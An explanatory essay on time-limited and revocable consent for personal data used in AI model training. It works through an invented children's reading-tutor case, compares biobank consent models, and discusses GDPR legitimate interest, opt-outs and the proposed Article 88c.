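# Time-limited and revocable consent for personal data used in model training

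## How personal data enters a model and what consent to it means

Companies and researchers train artificial intelligence models on large collections of text, images, sound and records. Much of this material is personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. Sometimes the developer asks that person for permission, usually through a one-time agreement that describes the use in general terms and has no end date. Consent is only one of several legal grounds for training on personal data. When a developer does rely on it, how long does the permission last, and what can anyone undo once it ends?

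The answer depends a good deal on what has happened to the data in the meantime. In an invented case, a parent lets a company train on recordings of their nine-year-old's voice in 2026. The company makes a reading tutor app that listens to children read aloud and corrects them. It trains a model in 2027, releases the model's weights openly in 2028 and trains a successor in 2029. The child turns 18 in 2035.

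### One recording, from microphone to model

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by more than a hundred experts, developers first collect and clean data, then train a base model, refine it for particular uses, build it into a product, release it and keep updating it. Different companies may handle different stages. One of the child's recordings would pass through them roughly like this:

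| Stage | In the invented case | Form in which the recording exists |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 2026: the app records the child reading a page aloud | An audio file, probably tied to an account |
| Dataset | 2026–27: staff cut, clean and label the audio | A separate item, now in several copies |
| Training run | 2027: software feeds the clips to the model | A separate item, with a growing effect on the weights |
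| Weights | 2027: the finished model | An effect on the weights only |
| Release | 2028: anyone may download the weights | The same effect, in every copy |
| Fine-tuned descendants | From 2028: other developers adapt the model | An effect that further training has altered |
| Outputs | From 2027: the model transcribes other children | Normally nothing separate, unless the model recites the record |
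| Successor | 2029: the company trains again | A separate item if the company reuses the dataset |

As long as the recording is a file, somebody can find it, play it and delete it. Finding every copy is a finite task, though it may take some work because staff preparing a dataset cut long recordings into clips, pair the clips with transcripts and back everything up.

The training run produces something of a different kind. A model's weights are the numbers inside it that training adjusts and that determine its outputs. A speech recogniser can have hundreds of millions of them. Early in the run they turn the child's audio into the wrong words. The software compares the model's transcript with the correct one, computes a number (the loss) for how far apart the two are, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Then it takes the next batch of clips and does the same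 again, many thousands of times. One step looks like this:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L(w_t; B_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of all the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ is the batch of clips, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The child's clip enters only through the batches that contain it, but every later step starts from weights the clip has already changed, so it affects those steps too. No single weight holds the recording, and subtracting the clip's direct changes afterwards would not give the model the company would have had without it, because the later steps would also have been different.

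Training does not change the audio file, so the company could delete the file the next day and still keep a model that the file helped shape. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, treat this as part of a "temporality problem". A person gives consent at one moment but cannot withdraw it in the same way, because traces of the data stay in the model's weights. Their point applies most strongly to models that already exist, and much less to stored recordings or future training runs.

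### What memorisation means

Most training records help a model learn general patterns, such as how nine-year-olds pronounce "th", and leave nothing recognisable in its weights. The model memorises others, meaning that it can reproduce or predict them because it was trained on them.

It is hard to show that a model produced a passage because it was trained on it, since a capable model can also produce text that was not in its training data. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) searched for a prompt that would make Llama 2 13B, a language model from Meta, produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They found one, which looks like memorisation, but the same method also produced a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. They therefore propose comparing training passages with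 similar passages from outside the training data. In a test with Wikipedia text, the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced unseen ten-token endings (a token is a word or part of one) about 24% as often as endings from its training data, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability.

A model can retain data that nobody is able to extract from it. Cooper and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B on whole books. In those tests, a passage could count as memorised even when the model's chance of producing it was around $10^{-27}$, too small for anyone to see it happen. If the reading-tutor company tries and fails to make its model recite the child's recording, it learns something about the risk of a leak but does not show that the recording left no trace.

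Language models memorise portions of their training data but not all of it (*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, 2026). In one experiment in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), a small language model memorised 3.72% of its fine-tuning data (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data). Across the paper's datasets, memorised sequences often occurred repeatedly, while almost all non-memorised sequences occurred once. The review *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that more sequences become memorised as models grow and training lengthens. On this evidence, a recording that occurs once in a large dataset is at the low end of the risk of memorisation, but these results are for text and may not fully apply to voice recordings.

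The evidence for speech is more direct. *A Review of Speech-centric Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) describes an attack in which someone plays a recogniser the phrase "lives in the 1st street" with silence where the name should be. A recogniser that has memorised the original sentence may write "Bob" in the gap. Membership inference, a different kind of test, is used only to determine whether a recording or a speaker was in the training data. Teixeira, Pizzi and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Membership Inference in ASR Model Auditing with Perturbed Loss Features* that a recogniser's error patterns alone worked well for identifying speakers in its training data, but that identifying single recordings took finer measurements of the loss. Earlier work cited in *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) found such signals in the internal representations of HuBERT, a speech model on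 which others build recognisers. So in 2035 somebody with an old tape of the child reading might be able to tell from the released weights that the company had trained on that voice, even if no prompt could make the model reproduce the recording.

There is no single legal answer to whether weights with such traces are themselves personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, told those authorities in its Opinion 28/2024 to decide case by case. Varytimidou reports in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* that, in the board's view, models trained with personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous".

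### After the weights leave the company

If the company had kept the weights on its own servers, it could have switched the model off at any time. The open release in 2028 removed that option. A hosting site can remove the files, which stops casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report* notes that nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Developers then build new models from those copies. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes the result as a tree with a pretrained model at the root, where each later model starts with its parent's weights and is trained further on a new task. The tutor model may well have a parent itself, since a small company would probably fine-tune someone else's speech model rather than build its own. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied Hugging Face,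 the main site for sharing open models, which then held more than two million of them. They describe a growing layer of intermediaries who fine-tune, compress and repackage other people's models. They also found that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and only 39% in 2025. A toymaker who builds on a descendant of the tutor model in 2031 may have no way to learn that an earlier model was trained on the child's voice, let alone to ask the child for consent.

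Further training does not reliably erase earlier data from a model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) compared a language model at training step 70,000 with the same model 70,000 steps later. The later version still showed a statistical trace of the earlier data and its order, with a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-66}$. The test pooled some 40,000 short samples, so it shows that the earlier data is still detectable as a whole, but not whether any single record is. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* reports that targeted fine-tuning can make a model leak memorised pretraining data that it did not readily output before.

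The company can make the 2029 successor in several ways. It can train on the old dataset again, in which case its software reads the file of the child's recording again, and that is a new use. It can start from the 2027 weights and inherit whatever they hold. Or it can use distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". Evidence on how much distillation reduces memorisation is mixed. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), distillation cut memorisation significantly compared with ordinary fine-tuning, although the student inherited some of it from the teacher. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, the student memorised 3.70% of its training data, practically the same as the 3.72% for direct fine-tuning on that data. A company that distils its successor therefore can't assume that the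 new model is free of the recordings. The simplest way to be sure is to remove them from the dataset and train without the old model's weights or outputs.

### What a consent fixes

Most of the thinking about consent comes from medical ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, valid consent in that field requires that the person has the capacity to decide, has enough information, and agrees voluntarily. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) builds on similar ideas and requires an indication of wishes that is "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous".

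In the reading-tutor case the child lacks capacity, so the parent decides. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) explain that when an online service relies on consent, the GDPR requires a parent to consent for a child under 16, though member states may lower that age to 13. Whether consent is voluntary depends on how the company asks. The EDPB gives the example of a photo-editing app that won't run unless users accept location tracking for advertising. Their consent is not freely given, because the app doesn't need the tracking to edit photographs. A tutor that wouldn't work unless the parent also agreed to model training would be open to the same objection, at least if it could teach reading without that training.

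A person can know what matters for a decision about consent without knowing every output a model will produce. Pistilli and Trevelin hold that informed consent to generative AI becomes impossible, because someone who lends their voice for one purpose cannot foresee every sentence a model might later generate in it. That seems too strong. Patients are never told everything either, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that bioethicists generally accept consent to research whose side effects nobody knows yet. In 2026 the company could tell the parent that it may publish the weights and that it will be unable to recall them. Leaving that out would be a much more serious defect than failing to predict the outputs.

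In the philosophers' formula for consent, A consents to B's doing something to A, under some description. The formula specifies who may act and what they may do, but it doesn't explicitly include how long the consent lasts, perhaps because an act like a surgical operation ends by itself. Training has no natural end, so consent to it must also specify a duration.

Consent can be vague about who may use the data, for what and for how long. "Who" may mean the tutor company alone or everyone who downloads its weights. "What" may mean improving the tutor or building any speech product. "How long" may apply to storing the recordings, starting new training runs with them or running an existing model, and a parent might reasonably want a different answer for each. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) describes an ideal in which participants learn what their data can be used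 for, how long others can keep it, and with whom and on what terms they can share it. That ideal is hard to meet for models trained on decades of repurposed brain recordings, because the participants in the original studies agreed to something else. The GDPR sets no time limit on consent. In the EDPB's reading, how long consent lasts depends on the context, the scope of the original consent and the person's expectations, and consent stops being valid if the processing changes considerably. An open release in 2028 looks like such a change if the 2026 consent mentioned only improving the tutor.

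Consent can end or continue in several ways. Withdrawal is a person's act of ending consent they have already given, as when the parent writes to the company in 2030 to tell it to stop. Expiry is the end of consent at a set date or event, without any act by the person. Renewal is new consent to continue a use when the earlier consent has ended or is about to end. Consent at majority is the first consent a person gives, as an adult, to the continued use of data collected in childhood. Many writers call this re-consent, although the reading tutor's former pupil would be deciding for the first time in 2035.

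## How biobanks ask for consent to research nobody can yet describe

Medical researchers have argued about open-ended consent since the 1990s because of biobanks, which store biological samples and linked health data for many future studies. Researchers draw on these collections for years or decades. Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019), in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, note that a biobank may supply dozens or hundreds of new projects a year. Nobody has planned most of these projects when a donor consents, so nobody can describe them to her.

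In a drug trial, doctors can tell a participant what they will do to her body and what might go wrong. Once a biobank has a donor's blood, hardly any physical risk remains. Mikkelsen and colleagues point instead to the risks that personal information may leak or that researchers may use the sample for something the donor finds objectionable. The chance of a leak depends mostly on the biobank's security and its rules for sharing data, so a donor would learn little about that risk from reading a full description of every study.

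### Five ways of asking

Suppose a woman gives blood to a biobank in 2026. In 2031 a university wants to include her sample in a diabetes study, and in 2032 a drug company wants to use her genetic data. What she sees and does depends on the consent model:

| Model | What she does in 2026 | What happens when the two studies come up |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | Agrees to one named study | She gets a description of each new study, and her sample stays out unless she agrees |
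| Broad consent | Reads what research the biobank permits and how it protects data, then agrees once | A committee checks each study, and nobody asks her |
| Tiered consent | Ticks categories, say yes to universities and no to companies | The university may use her sample and the company may not, and nobody asks her |
| Dynamic consent | Opens an account on a web platform and makes her first choices | She can see both studies on the platform and change her choices |
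| Meta consent | Chooses how she wants to be asked about each category, say broad consent for universities and specific consent for companies | She hears nothing about the diabetes study and gets a request about the company's |

Specific consent, given separately for each study, is the standard in clinical research. It is expensive for a biobank, and donors who don't answer drop out of the data, which can bias the results. Most biobanks have therefore adopted some form of broad consent, in which donors agree once to a described range of future research and a committee reviews each study. Critics say that such consent can't be informed, since donors don't know what the studies will be. Manson, a philosopher at Lancaster University, answers in *The biobank consent debate* that donors can still know what kinds of research and researcher they are agreeing to, and can make an informed decision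 about those.

Dynamic consent lets people manage their consent over time through a digital platform, where they can see uses of their data and change their choices. It overlaps with the other models. According to *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, participants might use such a platform to give broad consent to all research, to give it for some research only, or to pause their involvement. Mikkelsen and colleagues argue that a platform that sends a request for every study has the drawbacks of specific consent, even if each request costs less to send. Donors may also be answering at home beside a relative with strong views on the matter, with no staff there to notice any pressure.

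Tiered consent and meta consent both depend on categories, and Mikkelsen and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw them clearly enough. Much medical research at public institutions involves private partners, so a donor who ticks "public research" may also be allowing private involvement. A ticked box also doesn't record the donor's reasons. In their example, a donor agrees to cancer research, silently assuming that it won't involve cloning human tissue. If cloning later becomes an important technique in the field, the biobank will use her sample for it in good faith. Similarly, a parent who ticked "speech technology" with transcription in mind could find that it covered voice cloning. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* suggests that patients could help to draw up the categories. That might make the categories fairer, but research would still change after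 donors had consented.

Mikkelsen and colleagues prefer broad consent with two additions, neither of which gives the consent an end date. They want reviewers to check, separately from the usual ethical questions, whether each study falls within what donors agreed to. They also want the biobank to keep telling donors what it is doing, because a right to withdraw is of little use to someone who has forgotten that she is a donor.

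### Whether a biobank owes donors a choice of how to be asked

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed meta consent as a way between asking too often and asking only once. They set out most of the argument in *Meta consent* (2015) and *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data* (2017), and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Consent to the reuse of health data protects things that matter. It lets people approve or reject a project's purpose, guard against harms such as stigma, and control private information. It also protects trust in health professionals.
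2. Asking every person before every project would impede valuable research.
3. It would also make the consent worse, because people who get too many requests start to answer out of habit, and a habitual answer protects nobody.
4. People differ in what they want to be asked about and in how far they trust different researchers.
5. Respect for autonomy extends to people's wishes about how they give consent. (Manson quotes this step from another of their papers.)

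Ploug and Holm conclude that each person should choose a consent procedure in advance for each type of data and research. The options are specific consent, broad consent, blanket consent (use without further requests) and blanket refusal. If a study falls into several categories, the most restrictive choice would apply. Parents would choose for their children until they come of age, when they would make their own choices. They would then get regular reminders to revisit them.

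There is good evidence that people differ in the kind of consent they prefer. In 2016 Ploug and Holm invited 1,000 Danish adults to record their choices in a smartphone app, and 221 did so, half of them in under four and a half minutes. For public research, 45% gave blanket consent and 30% wanted a request every time. For private commercial research, the figures were 15% and 62%. At most 4% refused any given category outright. With a response rate of 22%, the sample probably overrepresents people who like managing things on a phone, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap between public and commercial research.

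Manson accepts that preferences differ but denies that they oblige a biobank to do anything. A donor might prefer to get a laptop, for example, but the biobank doesn't owe her one. A defender of meta consent can answer that a biobank must offer some consent procedure but needn't give out laptops. Manson replies that the procedure also has to serve everyone who stands to benefit from the research. He compares it to taxation, where people disagree about the right system but nobody would resolve the disagreement by letting each taxpayer choose one.

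Manson's central argument is that a truthful offer on fixed terms wrongs nobody. Suppose a friend asks to borrow a camera for a long holiday, and the owner agrees on condition that the friend gets in touch before using it in the rain. If the friend accepts and then uses it in a storm without getting in touch, the friend has wronged the owner. The owner has no complaint if the friend rejects the condition and borrows someone else's camera. Nor is the owner wronged if the friend says at the outset that getting in touch will be impossible, since the owner can still refuse to lend. In Manson's view, a biobank that offers only broad consent is like the friend who will be out of reach. It needs enough donors but no particular donor, so people who dislike its terms can decline to take part.

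He also doesn't think that respect for autonomy requires more. Researchers have to explain what they propose because going ahead without the donor's consent would violate her rights. That duty covers only their proposal. If they had a general duty to improve her decisions, the biobank might have to repair a leaking roof that was distracting her.

Manson also expects meta consent to cost more, though he admits that he has no reliable figures. A biobank would need a system for study-by-study requests even if most donors chose broad consent, because any of them could switch later. It would also have to track everyone's choices and avoid contacting people who had asked not to be contacted. If 30,000 donors chose to decide on each study, the biobank could use each donor's samples only if that donor responded to the request.

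Ploug and Holm replied in 2019 that this account of the costs was incomplete and that the camera analogy misrepresented how biobank research is conducted. Both points have some merit. A full account would include the donors a biobank loses because it gives them no way to accept university research but refuse commercial research. Lending a camera to a friend for one trip also differs from donating to a biobank, an intermediary that may spend decades supplying researchers the donor has never heard of. In *The case against meta-consent* (2020), Manson still maintains that meta consent is permissible but "both burdensome and ethically omissible".

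Manson seems to have the better argument about biobanks, as long as the fixed terms are themselves acceptable, a condition he states. But his argument works only if people receive an offer and can easily refuse it, and he limits his conclusion to biobanks, not other medical data. A patient can decline to join a biobank much more easily than she can avoid having a medical record, and records from routine care were a main concern of Ploug and Holm from the start. Much of the data that developers train on is more like the medical record. People write messages and post photographs for their own reasons, and a developer that collects these without asking hasn't given them a truthful offer they could refuse.

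### Dynamic consent in practice

The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol study (CHRIS), in northern Italy, has used dynamic consent since 2011. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) reports that 13,393 adults joined, above the target of 10,000. Each of them answered a series of questions on a screen at the study centre. To take part, they had to say yes to some, such as the one about blood samples. They could choose how to answer others, including whether the study could share coded data with outside institutions and what should happen to their samples after they died. They could change those answers later, online or by telephone. They also agreed to storage for 30 years.

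The study had permission from 99.7% of participants to share their data with research partners and from 98.6% to share it through scientific databases. Between 2011 and 2018 only 22 people, about one in 600, changed an answer, and the median change came 18 days after the original consent. Participants may have been content with their choices, or they may have forgotten about the platform. In a 2014 survey they said they valued being able to change their choices, but people can value that option and still rarely use it.

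A larger Australian project suggests that people's use of such a system depends partly on how it is presented to them. *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,212 people who had genetic screening as couples. Participants could give broad consent to future research or answer ten detailed questions about it. Only 23.5% answered the questions, but most of the others had never opened the page, which was an optional item on a dashboard, so the low figure is weak evidence that people prefer broad consent. Of 86 people who were shown the same questions during enrolment, 87% answered. Reminders and events had an effect too: 42 people changed their choices in the week after their test results arrived, and 43 did so after an email warning that the portal was about to close.

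The usual objection to asking people for consent repeatedly is consent fatigue. People who receive too many requests click from habit without reading them, or don't respond at all. Alexiou, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent*, add that dynamic consent may overload people with choices because they have to keep managing their settings. Mascalzoni and colleagues consider such worries mostly a misconception and say the problems did not appear in their ten years of practice. Their evidence does not support so broad a claim, because CHRIS participants gave broad consent within set areas of research, and the study then kept them informed without sending a request for every project. It therefore did not test the case in which fatigue is most likely.

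Some donors don't want more requests for consent. *The research relationship* describes focus groups in which UK Biobank participants felt that being asked again would contradict their altruistic reasons for joining, and saw the continuing ethical work as the biobank's job. But 57.5% of the Australians who answered the detailed questions wanted to be told every time anyone shared their data. Since a notice needs no reply, a platform could help reconcile these preferences by reporting every use and requesting a decision only about unusual ones.

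Extending dynamic consent across Europe would be much harder than running it in one Alpine district. *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data* (2026), a review of European law and technology, finds that countries disagree about when health research needs consent. Many health systems still record consent in PDF forms or free text that software can't act on, and there is no standard way to pass a withdrawal on to everyone who holds the data. The European Health Data Space, an EU framework whose main duties apply from 2029, will rely mainly on permits from public bodies, and researchers will work inside secure computing environments. According to the review, dynamic consent has more potential where people contribute data themselves, for example through health apps, but real-world evidence is limited and the effect of dynamic consent on engagement is mixed.

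Another risk is that researchers will avoid data if participants can change their consent. *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research* (brain organoids are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells) declined to recommend dynamic consent for wide use, partly because its working group expected researchers to choose other cell lines instead. AI developers with several datasets to choose from might well do the same.

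### What a company could copy from a biobank

A biobank's broad consent form is defensible largely because of the institution behind it. A company that trains models can copy the wording, but it usually has only parts of such an institution.

Independent review is one of the easier parts to add. *Legal issues in governing genetic biobanks* describes an internal committee at CHRIS that handles access to data and samples, overseen by an ethical board, a scientific board and an evaluation committee that includes participants. A company training on its customers' recordings usually has no comparable outside body, but it could set one up. The workload would be modest, because the reading-tutor company makes only three large decisions about the child's voice: the two training runs and the open release. A committee could check each of these against what the parent agreed to. The company could even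 ask the parent each time without causing much fatigue, though if dozens of other companies did the same, something like meta consent would become more attractive. Reviewing every later use of the model would be harder, because a speech model can have whatever uses its buyers think of, while a biobank study has a question and a protocol.

A biobank also controls access on behalf of its donors. CHRIS, for example, shares coded data with research partners only under binding agreements. A company that trains on its own users' data is both the custodian and the party that wants access, so nobody has the job of refusing access. The company could give the recordings to a separate body that admits developers under contract and makes them train inside a secure environment. That would control access to the recordings, but not to a model once it has left the environment.

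Contacting the people whose data was used ranges from easy to nearly impossible, depending on the organization. CHRIS knows who its donors are, and 99.7% of them agreed to be contacted again. The reading-tutor company probably has an email address for the parent, though perhaps none for the child, and it can't be sure that anyone will answer. A developer that trains on text and pictures from the web typically has no contact list, and to make one it would have to identify the people in its data, which would itself be an intrusion.

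A biobank can destroy a tube of blood and a company can delete an audio file, but neither can reverse every use already made of them. *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data* lists both aggregated datasets and trained models as irreversible uses. An average over 13,000 people ordinarily reveals nothing about any one of them, but a model may have memorised individual records, and its owner can keep running it and selling access to it for years after a withdrawal.

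Much of the argument for broad consent rests on public benefit. In *Meta consent*, society's interest in research can override the requirement to ask, and the UK Biobank participants had joined for altruistic reasons. People seem less willing to share their data with businesses. Of the Australians who answered the detailed questions, 78% would let universities use their samples and data, but only 34% would let commercial organisations do so. Commercial work can also benefit the public, since companies take part in medical research and a good reading tutor helps children to read. But when a company says that asking again would be a burden, the burden is usually a delay to a product, which is a weaker reason for not asking than a delay to a diabetes study. The company could offer something in return, such as a share of revenue, which the CHRIS rules provide for if the research makes money.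 It could also follow the majority in the Danish test and make specific consent the default for commercial training.

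## Consent, opt-out and legitimate interest in AI training today

Few AI developers ask people for specific consent, and many don't ask for consent at all. Cornelißen notes in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that in the EU they often train on personal data under another legal ground, called legitimate interest. They then leave it to people to object. Because these people never gave consent, they can't withdraw it or let it expire.

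The reading-tutor company could also decide in 2026 that it has a legitimate interest in training on the child's voice, mention this in its privacy notice and start training without asking the parent.

### What each ground lets a person do

The GDPR requires a company to have a legal ground for every use of personal data. Consent is one of six such grounds, so the law does not always require it.

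Legitimate interest allows a company to use personal data without asking people's permission, provided it first weighs its reasons against their interests. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are there, describes this assessment in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). The company identifies its own interest or a third party's, considers whether it needs the data to pursue that interest, and balances the use against people's rights, particularly children's.

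For the reading tutor, the first step is easy, since improving a speech recogniser is a lawful aim. The second is harder, because the company would not need this child's recordings if it could get an equally good model from paid child readers or from families who had agreed. The family's expectations matter in the third step. A parent who installs a reading app might expect the company to use recordings to improve the app, but is unlikely to expect it to publish weights that a toymaker can build on. The assessment could therefore support the 2027 training run but not the 2028 release.

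A company assesses for itself whether it can rely on legitimate interest, and it doesn't generally need a regulator's approval before it starts training. In March 2025, LinkedIn told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train generative AI on its European members' data. According to LexisNexis' *Irish DPC prompts LinkedIn to narrow and justify GDPR legitimate interests* (2025), the regulator's intervention led to a narrower plan, clearer information, safeguards for minors and an opt-out. The DPC did not approve the training and continued to monitor it.

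The two grounds give people different rights:

| | Consent | Legitimate interest |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The company asks and the person agrees | The company does the assessment and informs people |
| If the person does nothing | The company may not use the data | The company may use the data |
| How she stops the use | She withdraws, at any time and without giving a reason | She objects, on grounds that relate to her own situation |
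| Whether the company can refuse | No | Yes, if it shows compelling grounds that override hers |
| Erasure | She can demand it after withdrawing, unless another legal ground applies | She can demand it after objecting, unless the company has overriding grounds |

Neither withdrawal nor objection makes earlier lawful training unlawful, and what either requires of a finished model is a separate and harder question.

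Under the EDPB's guidelines on consent, a company that has asked for consent can't switch to legitimate interest if the consent turns out to be invalid. A company that asks a parent for consent therefore gives the family a stronger right to stop the training than one that never asks, so companies have a reason not to ask.

Legitimate interest has no fixed end date either, and lasts as long as the company's assessment holds. In *Legitimate Interests for Data in AI Training* (2025), the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a policy organisation that works with large companies, includes monitoring and review after the initial assessment. This review is probably the closest thing to an expiry date under this ground, but the company carries it out, and the person whose data is used may never hear of it.

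### What companies let people switch off

Many AI tools collect usage data by default and use it to improve the tools, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026). EFF thinks people should always be able to opt out of this. It also points out that telling a company not to train on data doesn't stop it from having access to that data.

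In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let users of their consumer chatbots opt out of having new conversations used for training. Opting out with Anthropic also kept stored chats out of future training runs, but it did not affect runs already under way or finished models. Someone who finds such a setting after two years of chatting with an assistant therefore can't use it to change the models trained in the meantime.

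Companies can change their terms for data use quickly, as Meta did in the autumn of 2026. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, reports that Meta rewrote its commercial terms in October to let it use content from websites connected to business accounts to "train" and improve its products. Artists and small business owners were furious. Meta then moved the start date from 30 October to 20 November, removed the word "train" and limited the uses to "advertising and business products". It kept the right to use the content to develop those products, which may still allow a good deal of machine learning.

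People in the EU and UK can object to Meta's use of their information for its AI. Cole reports that users have to find the privacy centre, open a form and explain why they object. Two users who posted walkthroughs said Meta had approved their objections. The option wasn't there when Cole checked the same settings from the United States. It appeared when Cole routed the connection through London, but the form returned an error saying it was available only in certain regions.

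So an opt-out may take some effort to find and use. The request for a reason comes from the GDPR's ordinary right to object, which depends on the person's "particular situation". A person withdrawing consent would not have to give a reason.

### Messages, and the other people in them

On 4 December 2026 the DPC took a much firmer line on private messages. It reported in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that several global technology companies, which it did not name, had planned to train models on data from their users' private messages. They would have collected it through AI agents and similar tools that users can connect to their email and messaging accounts. After discussions with the DPC, the companies committed not to do so.

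The DPC calls training on private communications "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and considers it contrary to the GDPR. No court has ruled on this interpretation in this case, but the DPC is the lead EU supervisor for these companies and says it will take further action if necessary.

The DPC told the companies that they may train on special category data, such as health information, only in full compliance with the GDPR, which gives such data extra protection. Several have committed not to use this data, and the DPC's talks with the companies continue. The DPC also reminded people of their right to opt out of model training and encouraged them to look up how to do so with each company.

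An opt-out does little for non-users. Suppose a woman emails her brother about her divorce, and he connects his inbox to an AI agent. He can read the company's terms and choose his settings, but she has no account with the company and probably doesn't know the agent exists, so she has no settings to change.

The brother can't consent for his sister, so better consent from him wouldn't solve this. Every private message involves at least two people, and a company relying on consent would need it from all of them. If it asked only the brother, it would need some other ground for using his sister's data, and she has the least reason to expect that use. It therefore makes more sense to prohibit such training altogether than to give people who use agents a clearer consent form.

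The same problem comes up with less private material. A wedding photographer who links a website to a business account on Instagram may be giving Meta pictures of the guests. The reading tutor may record a neighbour's child talking in the background, and the parent who installed the app has no authority to consent for that child. The GDPR normally requires a company to inform people whose data it got from another source, but makes an exception if this would take disproportionate effort. A developer with millions of such people in its dataset will probably try to rely on that exception, and those people will then have a right to object to the use of their data without knowing about it.

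### The proposed change to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding an article on AI training, Article 88c, to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. A Council draft from June 2026, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), reproduces the Commission's wording alongside the member states' changes.

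Under Article 88c, a company could rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI "where appropriate", unless another law required consent. The person's rights could still override that interest, "in particular where the data subject is a child". The article also provided for safeguards, such as using no more data than necessary and giving people more information and an "unconditional right to object".

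Agence Europe (2026) reported in April that the member states at first explicitly opposed the article, although the EU's data protection authorities had supported it in February provided there were safeguards. In a June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), the Council presidency argued that most of the safeguards repeated duties already in the GDPR, and that special wording for AI could prejudge how companies should balance interests in individual cases. It also saw no hierarchy among the legal grounds and didn't want to single one out. It therefore preferred a recital, an explanatory passage without binding force of its own.

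In September a leaked text from the next presidency, Ireland's, restored the article as 88bis. The European Trade Union Committee for Education, which campaigns against the change, objected in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the new version dropped several of the Commission's safeguards: an exclusion for children, and protections on data minimisation, transparency and the right to object.

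The complaint about children is inaccurate because the Commission's article never excluded them. It repeated a phrase from the GDPR's existing rule on legitimate interest that gives children's interests particular weight in the balancing test. The union committee accepts that this rule remains formally unchanged. Under either the existing rule or the Commission's article, a company could train on children's data if its assessment came out in its favour. The committee's stronger point is that the general test contains no specific protection for pupils, whose schools collect data about them every day.

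The change to the right to object is more serious. The article that the Council agreed in October refers to the GDPR's existing right in Article 21, which is the weaker, conditional right in the table above. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the Austrian privacy group founded by Max Schrems, notes that this right would apply even without the reference. The Commission's text would have let the woman in the earlier example stop a company from training on her data without giving a reason, whereas under the Council's text the company could ask for her grounds and try to override them.

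The Council would allow special category data to remain only if it was "incidental", meaning the developer had not set out to collect it. Cornelißen explains that a company that found such data would have to delete it or, if deletion was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

People disagree about how much the article would change. noyb says it would make the use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, including old chats and data about people who were never a company's customers. Cornelißen reads it as confirming what many companies already do, with the balancing test still in place. Cornelißen's reading seems more accurate, since the article refers to the existing rule on legitimate interest, which includes that test. But noyb's worry has some basis. Once the law names AI development as a legitimate interest, a company hardly has to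 argue that its interest is legitimate, and a regulator may find it harder to decide against the company when weighing that interest against people's rights. The Council presidency warned in June that special wording for AI might prejudge the balance.

None of this is law yet. The Council announced its position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, though the German objections it describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment more than AI training. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only then. Parliament was still deeply divided in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). The unconditional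 right to object could therefore still return.

### Whether an objection can replace consent

The practical case for legitimate interest is that a developer training on web text can't contact most of the people whose data it contains. Using only the data of people who answered a consent request might also produce a worse model. A speech recogniser trained on families who answer emails from app companies could easily do badly with the accents of families who don't.

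The Commission's explanatory text, which the Council of the EU reproduces in its June draft, suggests that companies consider whether the training benefits the person and society, for instance by reducing bias or making services more accessible. A reading tutor that understands children with speech difficulties would be an example of such a benefit.

CIPL, whose paper draws on discussions among data protection officers at leading companies, also presents legitimate interest as the more accountable choice. These companies have a stake in the answer, but the argument is reasonable. A consent form can shift responsibility to a parent who clicks "agree" without reading. Legitimate interest at least requires the company to work out why it needs the data and what harm using it might do, even if nobody complains.

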